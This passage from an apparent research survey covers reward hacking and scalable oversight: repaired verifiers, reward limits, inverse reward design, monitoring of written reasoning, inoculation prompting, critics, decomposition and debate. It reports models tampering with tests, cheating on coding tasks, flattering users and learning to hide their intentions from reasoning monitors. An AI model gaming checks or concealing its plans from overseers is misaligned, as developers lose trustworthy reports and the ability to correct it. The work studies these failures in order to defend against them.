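Much of the dispute between the first two views is about terminology. Both sides accept that people can be misled, that reward models can learn the wrong reward from good labels, and that the two failures may need different fixes. If both sides knew R, J and T for every output, they could agree on what had gone wrong and still disagree about whether to call it misspecification.

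The terms "outer alignment" and "under-specification" cause similar confusion. Ngo describes outer alignment as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, while Hubinger uses the term for overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that misspecification is often due to under-specification. DeepMind's researchers instead associate under-specification with goal misgeneralisation, since a specification can be correct in everything it covers and still be consistent with several goals.

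To test whether better evaluation would lead developers to repair bad rewards, researchers could follow one company's models over several years, using tasks of similar difficulty. Some tasks would allow cheating that any programmer would recognise, and others would tend to produce errors that only a few specialists could find. If limited evaluation is the underlying cause, obvious cheating should fall towards zero while the hidden errors persist. If obvious cheating continues despite serious attempts to stop it, designing a good reward is a separate problem. Current comparisons between companies can't settle this, because companies differ in their training methods and priorities as well as in what their evaluators can see.

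Another experiment could compare the effects of evaluation and generalisation. Researchers would train different starting models on the same rewards, then train copies of one starting model on rewards from better and worse evaluators. They would test all of them in situations that training had not covered. Suppose the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 5% to 40% across the starting models but only from 18% to 22% across the evaluators. That would suggest that inductive biases mattered more than the quality of evaluation, at least for the models and evaluators tested. The opposite pattern would favour the view that evaluation is the root problem. Researchers can score the experiment only where they can recognise misbehaviour, so applying the result to systems more capable than any available evaluator would require extrapolation.

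## Proposals for making rewards harder to game

Developers can try to prevent reward hacking by repairing the reward, limiting how hard the system optimises it, or making the system treat it as uncertain. They can also monitor the system for cheating, or change what it learns from cheating. These proposals differ in how much they depend on someone being able to recognise a hack.

### Repairing tests and environments

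The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes that models exploit. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes isomorphic verification, which checks an answer again on a logically equivalent version of the task. Suppose a model has to find a rule that picks out Anna, Ben and Carl from a list of people. It could answer "Anna, Ben or Carl" and pass a simple check. If the checker then renames everyone but keeps their ages and jobs the same, the list of names fails, while a real rule such as "people over 40" still works.

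*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, applies repairs of this kind to coding agents. The team judges reward signals by whether they are scalable (practical to produce for every training attempt), faithful (reflecting what the user wants) and robust (staying accurate on unusual outputs and under optimisation pressure).

Most signals meet only two of these criteria. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but stronger models learn to exploit them. The team considers expert review faithful and robust but too expensive to scale. That view of experts is optimistic, since evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often approved wrong answers from the trained model.

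The team tried four kinds of verifier:

| Verifier | Tasks | How it judges | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite, plus a monitor | Fixing bugs in real software | Runs tests and looks for cheating | Passes involving a detected hack fell from 28.57% to 0.56% |
| Interactive judge | Building web pages | Operates the page in a browser and applies a rubric | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
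| Users | Everyday programming | An AI system extracts approval and disapproval from users' messages | Up 13.3 percentage points on a private benchmark |
| Automated agent | Long projects | Inspects and tests the finished code | Training data it selected beat a random sample |

For the bug-fixing tasks, the team first removed unfair tasks. Some instructions referred to Slack discussions that the agent couldn't see, and some tests expected the program to reproduce a typo. The team also deleted later changes from each project's history, because they could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it.

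These repairs seem to have made tampering less effective. In a sample of training attempts by a Qwen model, 60.0% passed overall, but only 41.5% of those that tampered with the evaluation code passed. However, agents may tamper more on hard tasks, which would also lower the pass rate. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, opened files and network access, and penalises suspicious patterns. During training, another AI agent reviews recent attempts and adds new patterns for the monitor to check. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks that the agent passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

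The monitor that supplied the training penalty also classified passes as clean or hacked, so these figures would count any shortcut it missed as an honest success. The total pass rate, clean and hacked combined, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. The agent therefore lost some of the successes that cheating had brought, but the total doesn't show how many of the remaining passes were honest.

When a judge scored web pages using only their source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code. Scoring pages by operating them in a browser removed this incentive, because extra code no longer raised the score unless it changed how the page looked or worked. An earlier rubric-based judge had ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Training rewards individual outputs, so agreement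 on individual comparisons is more relevant to the judge's use as a reward.

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers. It labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between a coding assistant and the company's senior engineers. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the rounds contained negative feedback and 3.5% contained positive feedback. Senior engineers are probably harder to mislead about code than most users, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that ordinary users' approval can work badly as a reward.

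Repairing a reward depends heavily on recognising hacks. Someone has to identify each kind of hack at least once, after which a program can check every attempt for it. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving their verifiers.

### Limiting optimisation

A developer who can't find every loophole can try to stop training before the system exploits the worst ones. Early stopping aims for the peak of the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues measured. DeepSeek did something similar when it confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps of training. The usual RLHF penalty on KL divergence from the starting model serves the same purpose. Developers must choose when to stop or how strong to make the penalty, and finding the best setting requires some trusted measure of quality.

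In a reward ensemble, developers train several reward models, for instance on different samples of the data, and treat disagreement among them as a warning by rewarding each output according to its lowest score. Suppose three reward models give an honest answer scores of 7, 7 and 6, and a padded answer scores of 10, 9 and 3. The honest answer earns the higher reward, 6 against 3, even though the padded answer has the higher average, 7.3 against 6.7.

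An ensemble can penalise the padding without anyone recognising it, but only if at least one of its members scores it low. If all three learned from raters who mistake confidence for accuracy, they may all give a confident error a 9. Ensembles can therefore reduce the part of R − J that comes from the quirks of a single reward model, but they don't correct errors in the evaluators' careful verdict J. They can also penalise a good but unusual answer if the reward models disagree about it.

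Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how far a policy can safely move from a reference policy. Their proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If both gains are measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

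Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies behave. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 6.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. If the new policy does something 10% of the time that the reference policy does 0.01% of the time, this adds about 0.7 to the KL divergence and about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. If the reference policy does it only 0.0001% of the time, the KL contribution rises to about 1.2, while the chi-squared contribution rises to about 10,000.

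Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations that the policies reach, as well as their actions. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy, but over time its patients' blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. The true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice for the same simulator.

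The table shows the median true reward from five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
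| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the chatbot, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent, and the advantage over the KL penalty was small. Limits also restrict how well a policy can perform. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any of the limited policies.

The table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The theorem suggests a value, but that value depends on r, which someone has to estimate by judging ordinary behaviour.

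However, nobody has to recognise the hack, and the theorem holds whatever causes the proxy to differ from the true reward. It applies even to a reward that copies people's mistaken judgements, as long as those judgements correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. But if the same people estimate that correlation, they will probably overestimate it.

A more targeted approach is to look for exploits directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" to exploit a reward and an "Auditor" to detect the exploits. The experiments covered sycophancy, padded answers and gaming of code tests. After training on all three together, the rates were 39.2% for sycophancy and 21.4% for code gaming, only slightly higher than when training targeted one kind at a time.

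The Auditor was less useful against kinds of hacking it hadn't seen, so someone still has to anticipate the main kinds. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, it could tell a random hacked output from a random honest one 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was trained or tested on code gaming instead, the figure was only 55% to 62%.

### Treating the reward as evidence

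In all of these methods, the system still treats the reward it receives as the goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The designer presumably chose a reward that worked well in the situations they had in mind, so the robot should trust it there and be less certain elsewhere. The central assumption is

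P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the training behaviour it produces)

where β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point for each step. On the training map, it can take a six-step route along a dirt path or a four-step route that crosses two squares of grass. The designer considers two reward functions, one that penalises grass enough to keep the robot on the path and one that ignores grass, and chooses the first. The robot has to determine whether the true penalty for each grass square is 2 points or 0.

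| True cost of a grass square | Value of the dirt path | Value of the grass route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 0 | 14 | 16 |

With β = 1, if grass were harmful, the designer would penalise it with probability e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + e¹²), or about 88%, compared with about 12% if it were harmless. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely would be about 88% confident that grass is harmful after seeing the penalty.

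Now suppose the robot enters a place with lava, which the designer never thought about. No training map contained lava, so rewards that penalise it, ignore it or favour it would all have produced the same behaviour in training. The stated reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot keeps its initial beliefs. Suppose it considers values of −30, 0 and +30 per lava square equally likely. It can reach the target in four steps by crossing one lava square, or in eight steps on dirt.

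The stated reward, taken literally, ignores lava, so the lava route is worth 16 and the dirt route 12. Averaging over the three possibilities also gives 16 for the lava route, so uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's choice. The robot also has to be cautious, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case. It then takes the dirt route, because the lava route could be worth as little as −14.

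Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach on simulated maps where about 5% of the squares were lava. Cautious robots that reasoned about the designer's intentions entered the lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava sensor and saw only 50 numerical features of each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

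This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it could ask the designer instead. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out what behaviour many possible rewards would produce. And it works well only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the robot considers.

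The designer has to judge the training behaviour correctly, although nobody has to foresee the lava or recognise the damage afterwards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes this requirement explicit by assuming that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. If the owner of the flat wrongly believes that the harmful polish is good for the floor, rewarding its use will make the robot more confident that the owner wants it used. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic biases for future work. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that correcting them would require assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

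### Monitoring written reasoning

When a language model reasons in text before acting, evaluators can use that text as another source of evidence. An evaluator who can't follow a complicated program may still understand a sentence in which the model plans to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model during its training on coding tasks.

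The model had found two ways to avoid the tests, and both worked in nearly every training environment. The researchers could detect both afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how many cases the monitor had missed.

| What the monitor saw | Share of these hacks it caught |
|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and written reasoning | 95% |

The monitor flagged one of the two hacks before the research team noticed it, and the team then fixed the faults that had allowed both. The 95% figure applies only to these two very common hacks, because the researchers had no reliable count of rarer ones.

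In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a less advanced model whenever the monitor found suspicious reasoning. At first, the model solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. With further training, however, it learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. It cheated less than the unpenalised model but still did so at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

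The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning, so one that also saw the actions would probably have caught some of the cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that they could have stopped training before the model began to hide its intentions, but only because they had built tasks on which they could measure cheating directly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against strong training pressure on written reasoning. The Qwen team's monitor penalised actions rather than reasoning, but agents could likewise learn to cheat in ways it didn't recognise.

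A flawed reward can also make reasoning less informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on misspecified rewards hacked at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% of the time on two other kinds of task. Monitors that read the models' reasoning failed to identify the hacking. On coding tasks, the monitors did better when the reasoning included a draft of the solution, but the reasoning sometimes shrank to short, uninformative phrases. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger GPT-5.6-luna as the monitor raised two measures of performance by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

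OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some reassurance, since models with little control over what they write while reasoning should find it hard to hide a plan deliberately. But the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment didn't need that control, because training gradually favoured reasoning that the monitor accepted.

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activations. *hacktrace* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of several defences in which a penalty based on a probe of these activations nearly eliminated reward hacking. However, Wen and colleagues had much less success with their own probe.

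Monitoring requires something that can recognise a hack, but a weaker model can catch a stronger one if the stronger one writes down its plan. Monitoring works less well when a model doesn't describe what it is doing as cheating, as with the models that treated exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

### Inoculation prompting

The harm from reward hacking can spread beyond the original task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it earned no reward for sycophancy. Inoculation prompting permits the shortcut during training, which is meant to stop this spread without removing the loophole. A model that has permission to edit tests is following instructions when it does so, so rewarding the edit does not also reward disobedience.

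MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the best-known test of this idea in November 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. MacDiarmid's team used reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production setting, and the models reasoned in writing throughout. Models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways, both in conversations and when working as agents.

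Ordinary safety training with human feedback eliminated the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the tests didn't include the permission that the models had received in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their initial training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

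Smaller experiments have produced similar reductions. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The models gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time without inoculation and 0.2% to 0.3% of the time with a strong inoculation prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models worked on arithmetic puzzles and could alter the test that checked their answers. With the inoculation prompt, they cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts. The models almost never cheated once the researchers removed the prompt.

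That contrast also suggests how inoculation can fail. The models still had the tendency to cheat, and had learned to do so when a certain prompt was present. To find out what else might trigger such behaviour, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code while a prompt described it as a malicious assistant. The resulting model gave misaligned answers even when a new prompt described it as truthful or direct. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this.

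Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the format used for those answers, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters nearly eliminated this in tests without such a prompt, but the rate was close to 100% in tests that included it. Even telling the model during a test never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the behaviour at a substantial rate.

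Two features of Anthropic's method, training the model on its own outputs and including written reasoning, seem to weaken such triggers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the original prompt triggered misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if the model had written the training examples itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% when the examples included reasoning.

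These experiments all trained models to imitate examples rather than using reinforcement learning, so they can't tell us how much hidden misbehaviour remains in Claude. But they show that a low rate of misbehaviour on standard tests is weak evidence that inoculation has worked, because the tests may not contain the trigger. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, report that they can reduce the problem with few resources by using consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with or without a particular cue.

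Inoculation can cover hacks that developers haven't discovered, because the permission it gives can be general. Developers still have to suspect that a task can be gamed, and they need some way to recognise the wider misbehaviour when they test for it. Inoculation also leaves the reward flawed. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that cheated on nearly every puzzle had few chances to learn how to solve one.

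### Appeals, confessions and audits

Since each defence can fail, developers could combine several and design training as an institution, like a legal system. Courts also must decide cases when any participant may be mistaken or dishonest and nobody has direct access to the truth, so they separate roles, allow appeals, keep records and let one body check another.

A right of appeal would let an agent report during training that a task is impossible or that its tests are wrong. Without one, an agent facing an impossible task can earn reward only by cheating. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated much less on large tasks when it could flag them for a human, which provides some support for the proposal. An appeal would have to include easily checked evidence, such as the name of a missing file, so that agents couldn't avoid difficult tasks just by appealing.

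The agent could also state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and receive a penalty of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose half of all similar appeals succeed. An agent that always claims a 90% chance has an average penalty of 0.41, while one that claims 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. Exaggeration therefore doesn't pay.

Under one proposal, an agent would finish a task and then report any cheating in a separate confession, earning reward for the confession's accuracy. A verifier would independently examine the same work, using an archive of earlier hacks. If the verifier's findings disagreed with the confession, a more powerful verifier would investigate. Developers would have to keep the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the task, or the agent might cheat to have something to confess.

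The confession and the verifier could also agree because both had missed or concealed a hack, so the system would need random audits. If developers audited 2% of attempts and the auditor recognised every hack it saw, a hack that the agent used in 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance of being caught at least once. If the auditor recognised only 10% of the hacks it saw, the chance would fall to about 18%.

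No experiment has yet tested the whole arrangement. A verifier rewarded for finding faults might invent unreasonable tests, and agents and verifiers trained together might develop the same blind spots, so the verifiers would miss the agents' mistakes. The design reduces the effort of judging work by reserving the most careful review for disputed and randomly chosen cases, but a person must still decide the hardest of these on final appeal.

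## Proposals for helping people evaluate: critique, decomposition and debate

The person who decides a final appeal can correct only the mistakes they recognise. Another group of proposals therefore has AI systems help evaluators, for example by criticising the work, splitting it into smaller questions or debating it. The aim is to bring J, the evaluators' careful verdict, closer to the true value T.

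### Checking and doing

These proposals assume that checking work is easier than doing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Writing the code for a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but as *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out, anyone can quickly see whether the site works. *my ai model delta compared to christiano* attributes a strong form of this assumption, that solutions to problems are generally easy to verify, to Paul Christiano, who helped invent several of the methods below.

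Checking work is not always easier than producing it. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is far harder. In both examples, the person producing the work can choose a convenient case, while the checker has to handle whatever arrives, including work designed to fool them.

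The usual reply is that checkers can refuse work they can't check. An employer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does, and someone who produced a number by multiplying primes can supply the factors. This works if an easily checked solution exists and is nearly as good as the alternatives. It doesn't help checkers who wrongly believe they have understood the work, like the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues whose own tests passed faulty programs.

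A more modest premise is that checking a criticism is easier than finding one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, they could decide much more easily whether it was real. Someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that no others remain, and a critic's failure to report any is reassuring only if it would have found and reported a serious one.

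### AI critics

In the simplest arrangement, one model produces the work, a second lists problems with it, and a person decides which problems are real. Saunders and colleagues studied this arrangement for summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built a critic for code written by language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) states that the code critic also helped people find flaws, but that AI critics sometimes report problems that do not exist.

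Even a fairly good critic can raise more false alarms than correct objections. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A critic objects to 18 of these and also, wrongly, to 24 of the 80 sound programs, so 18 of its 42 objections, or 43%, are correct. An evaluator who accepted every objection would reject 24 sound programs. By checking each objection, the evaluator could avoid this and still catch the 18 buggy programs, with 42 specific claims to check instead of 100 programs to search.

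More capable critics will not necessarily solve the problem. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Elasky and colleagues measured when a critic helps an AI judge evaluate a stronger model. The stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with each answer and argued its case. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments. For comparison, the answering model also defended its answers to the judge without a critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to classifying correct and incorrect answers.

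| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Effect of adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved, taking its objections on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge checks its claims, before relying on it.

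The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong answers. The judge's rate of endorsing them fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly the same. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the mistake. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less work.

Human judges may be harder to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines people who know that an AI system is usually right but sometimes wrong. In one study, two groups did online research on claims from GPT-4's long answers, and one group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to investigate them. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is not trivial.

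Critics can also be weaker than the model they criticise. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak supervisor comments on a strong model's answers without having to solve the task or give a verdict, and the strong model learns from the comments. This training improved strong models on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. The approach assumes the comments don't mislead the model, which is hard to ensure if the supervisor shares the evaluators' mistaken beliefs.

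### Dividing a long task

Even with a critic's help, a person still has to judge the whole task. Decomposition splits the task into parts that a person or a weaker model can handle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a language model that has to read hundreds of pages of records to work out which laws a company has broken. Having an expert read them all would be very expensive, especially for a single training label.

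Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, could handle a 400-page file as follows:

1. A person splits the question into 40 smaller ones, each about ten pages, and gives each to a copy of the current model.
2. The person reads the answers, asks follow-up questions and combines everything into a verdict.
3. Developers train a new model to reach that verdict directly from the whole file.
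4. The person uses copies of the new model on a harder question, such as whether 40 companies with 16,000 pages of records between them fixed their prices.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses similar help to judge an answer instead of constructing one. An agent reads the file and writes a legal report by any method. Several AI assistants then help the evaluator check the report. One finds the passages it cites, and another matches payments to invoices. The evaluator scores many reports this way, and a reward model learns from the scores and provides the reward used to train the agent. People trained the assistants in the same way on easier tasks, and the finished agent can become an assistant for evaluating something harder, such as advice on a merger.

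Both methods can accumulate errors. If a verdict depends on 40 answers, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 67%, assuming independent errors. Training then passes any mistakes on to the next model. Dividing the task can also hide the problem. Page 12 might record a gift to a safety inspector and page 390 the inspector's approval of a factory. Neither looks suspicious on its own, so someone has to think to ask about the connection.

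*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which William Saunders and colleagues gave each judge only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but they differed widely on individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks are better than one big one. For example, a reviewer can check a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. If the product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five such checks at most about 3% of the time. If the reviewer does each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct product passes all five about 95% of the time. More checks would catch more wrong products but would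 also make the reviewer more likely to reject a correct one by mistake.

The guarantee depends on knowing how often a check exposes a false claim. We can calculate that rate for matrices, but nobody has a comparable rate for checking whether an experiment on one AI system is evidence about another.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

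*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate could settle whether a large change to a program is correct. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The second disputes a step that uses a function from an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

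Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Suppose someone claims that the first player in a board game can force a win within ten moves, five by each player, and that each player always has 30 legal moves. A written proof would have to cover every possible sequence of replies by the opponent, or about 24 million (30⁵) lines of play. In a debate, the debater making the claim plays the first player, the other debater plays the opponent, and the judge checks only the one game they play. With perfect play, the first debater wins exactly when the claim is true.

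A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP by reading one written proof. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class, by watching a debate between optimal debaters. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an enormous amount of time. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last step right.

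### Arguments that hide their flaws

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. But the dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so if the rules require a challenge to one of them, the dishonest debater will almost certainly win.

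In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts that nobody can resolve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. One earlier solution requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, but for a large program they would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

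Their own solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the two sides different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999%. This implies an average of one false claim among the million, which is consistent with the number not being prime. Alice can't find the factor either, so she can't reliably show that any of the probabilities is wrong, and her false argument fails.

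However, some true arguments also fail. If the number were prime, Bob could give the same probabilities, and each would be off by only one part in a million, too little for Alice to gain by challenging it. She would need an argument whose conclusion does not depend on such tiny differences, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, whether or not the argument is stable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting claims.

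An earlier version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability by how likely a smaller claim is given the others. The corrected version uses each claim's overall probability. The proofs do not show that important questions usually have stable arguments, or that training would find the honest strategies.

### Debates in front of people

The first clear successes came from experiments where the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part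 of the earlier gain may have come from debaters quoting the hidden passage rather than exposing bad reasoning.

Both studies also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Consultancy looks especially weak when researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant would usually argue for the answer it believed. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the answering model defend its own solution.

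*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

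| Setting | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one human judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, human judges with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, GPT-5.2 as judge | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Debate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Individual human judges improved by a statistically significant amount, but much of the gain only brought them up to the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate they were still wrong 42% of the time, so their verdicts would make a poor training reward. On a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

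AI judges benefited less consistently, and adding more of them did not significantly help. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, judges who began in a correct minority gave up the correct answer more often than judges who began in a mistaken minority adopted it. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

Debate also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric could remove this advantage. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote either the true side's arguments or the false side's to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that the reader might cling to.

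The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four had a significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average doesn't measure the effect of typical rhetoric. But training would select for effective tricks in much the same way. If both sides learned them, the effects might cancel out, unless some tricks are more useful for defending falsehoods than truths.

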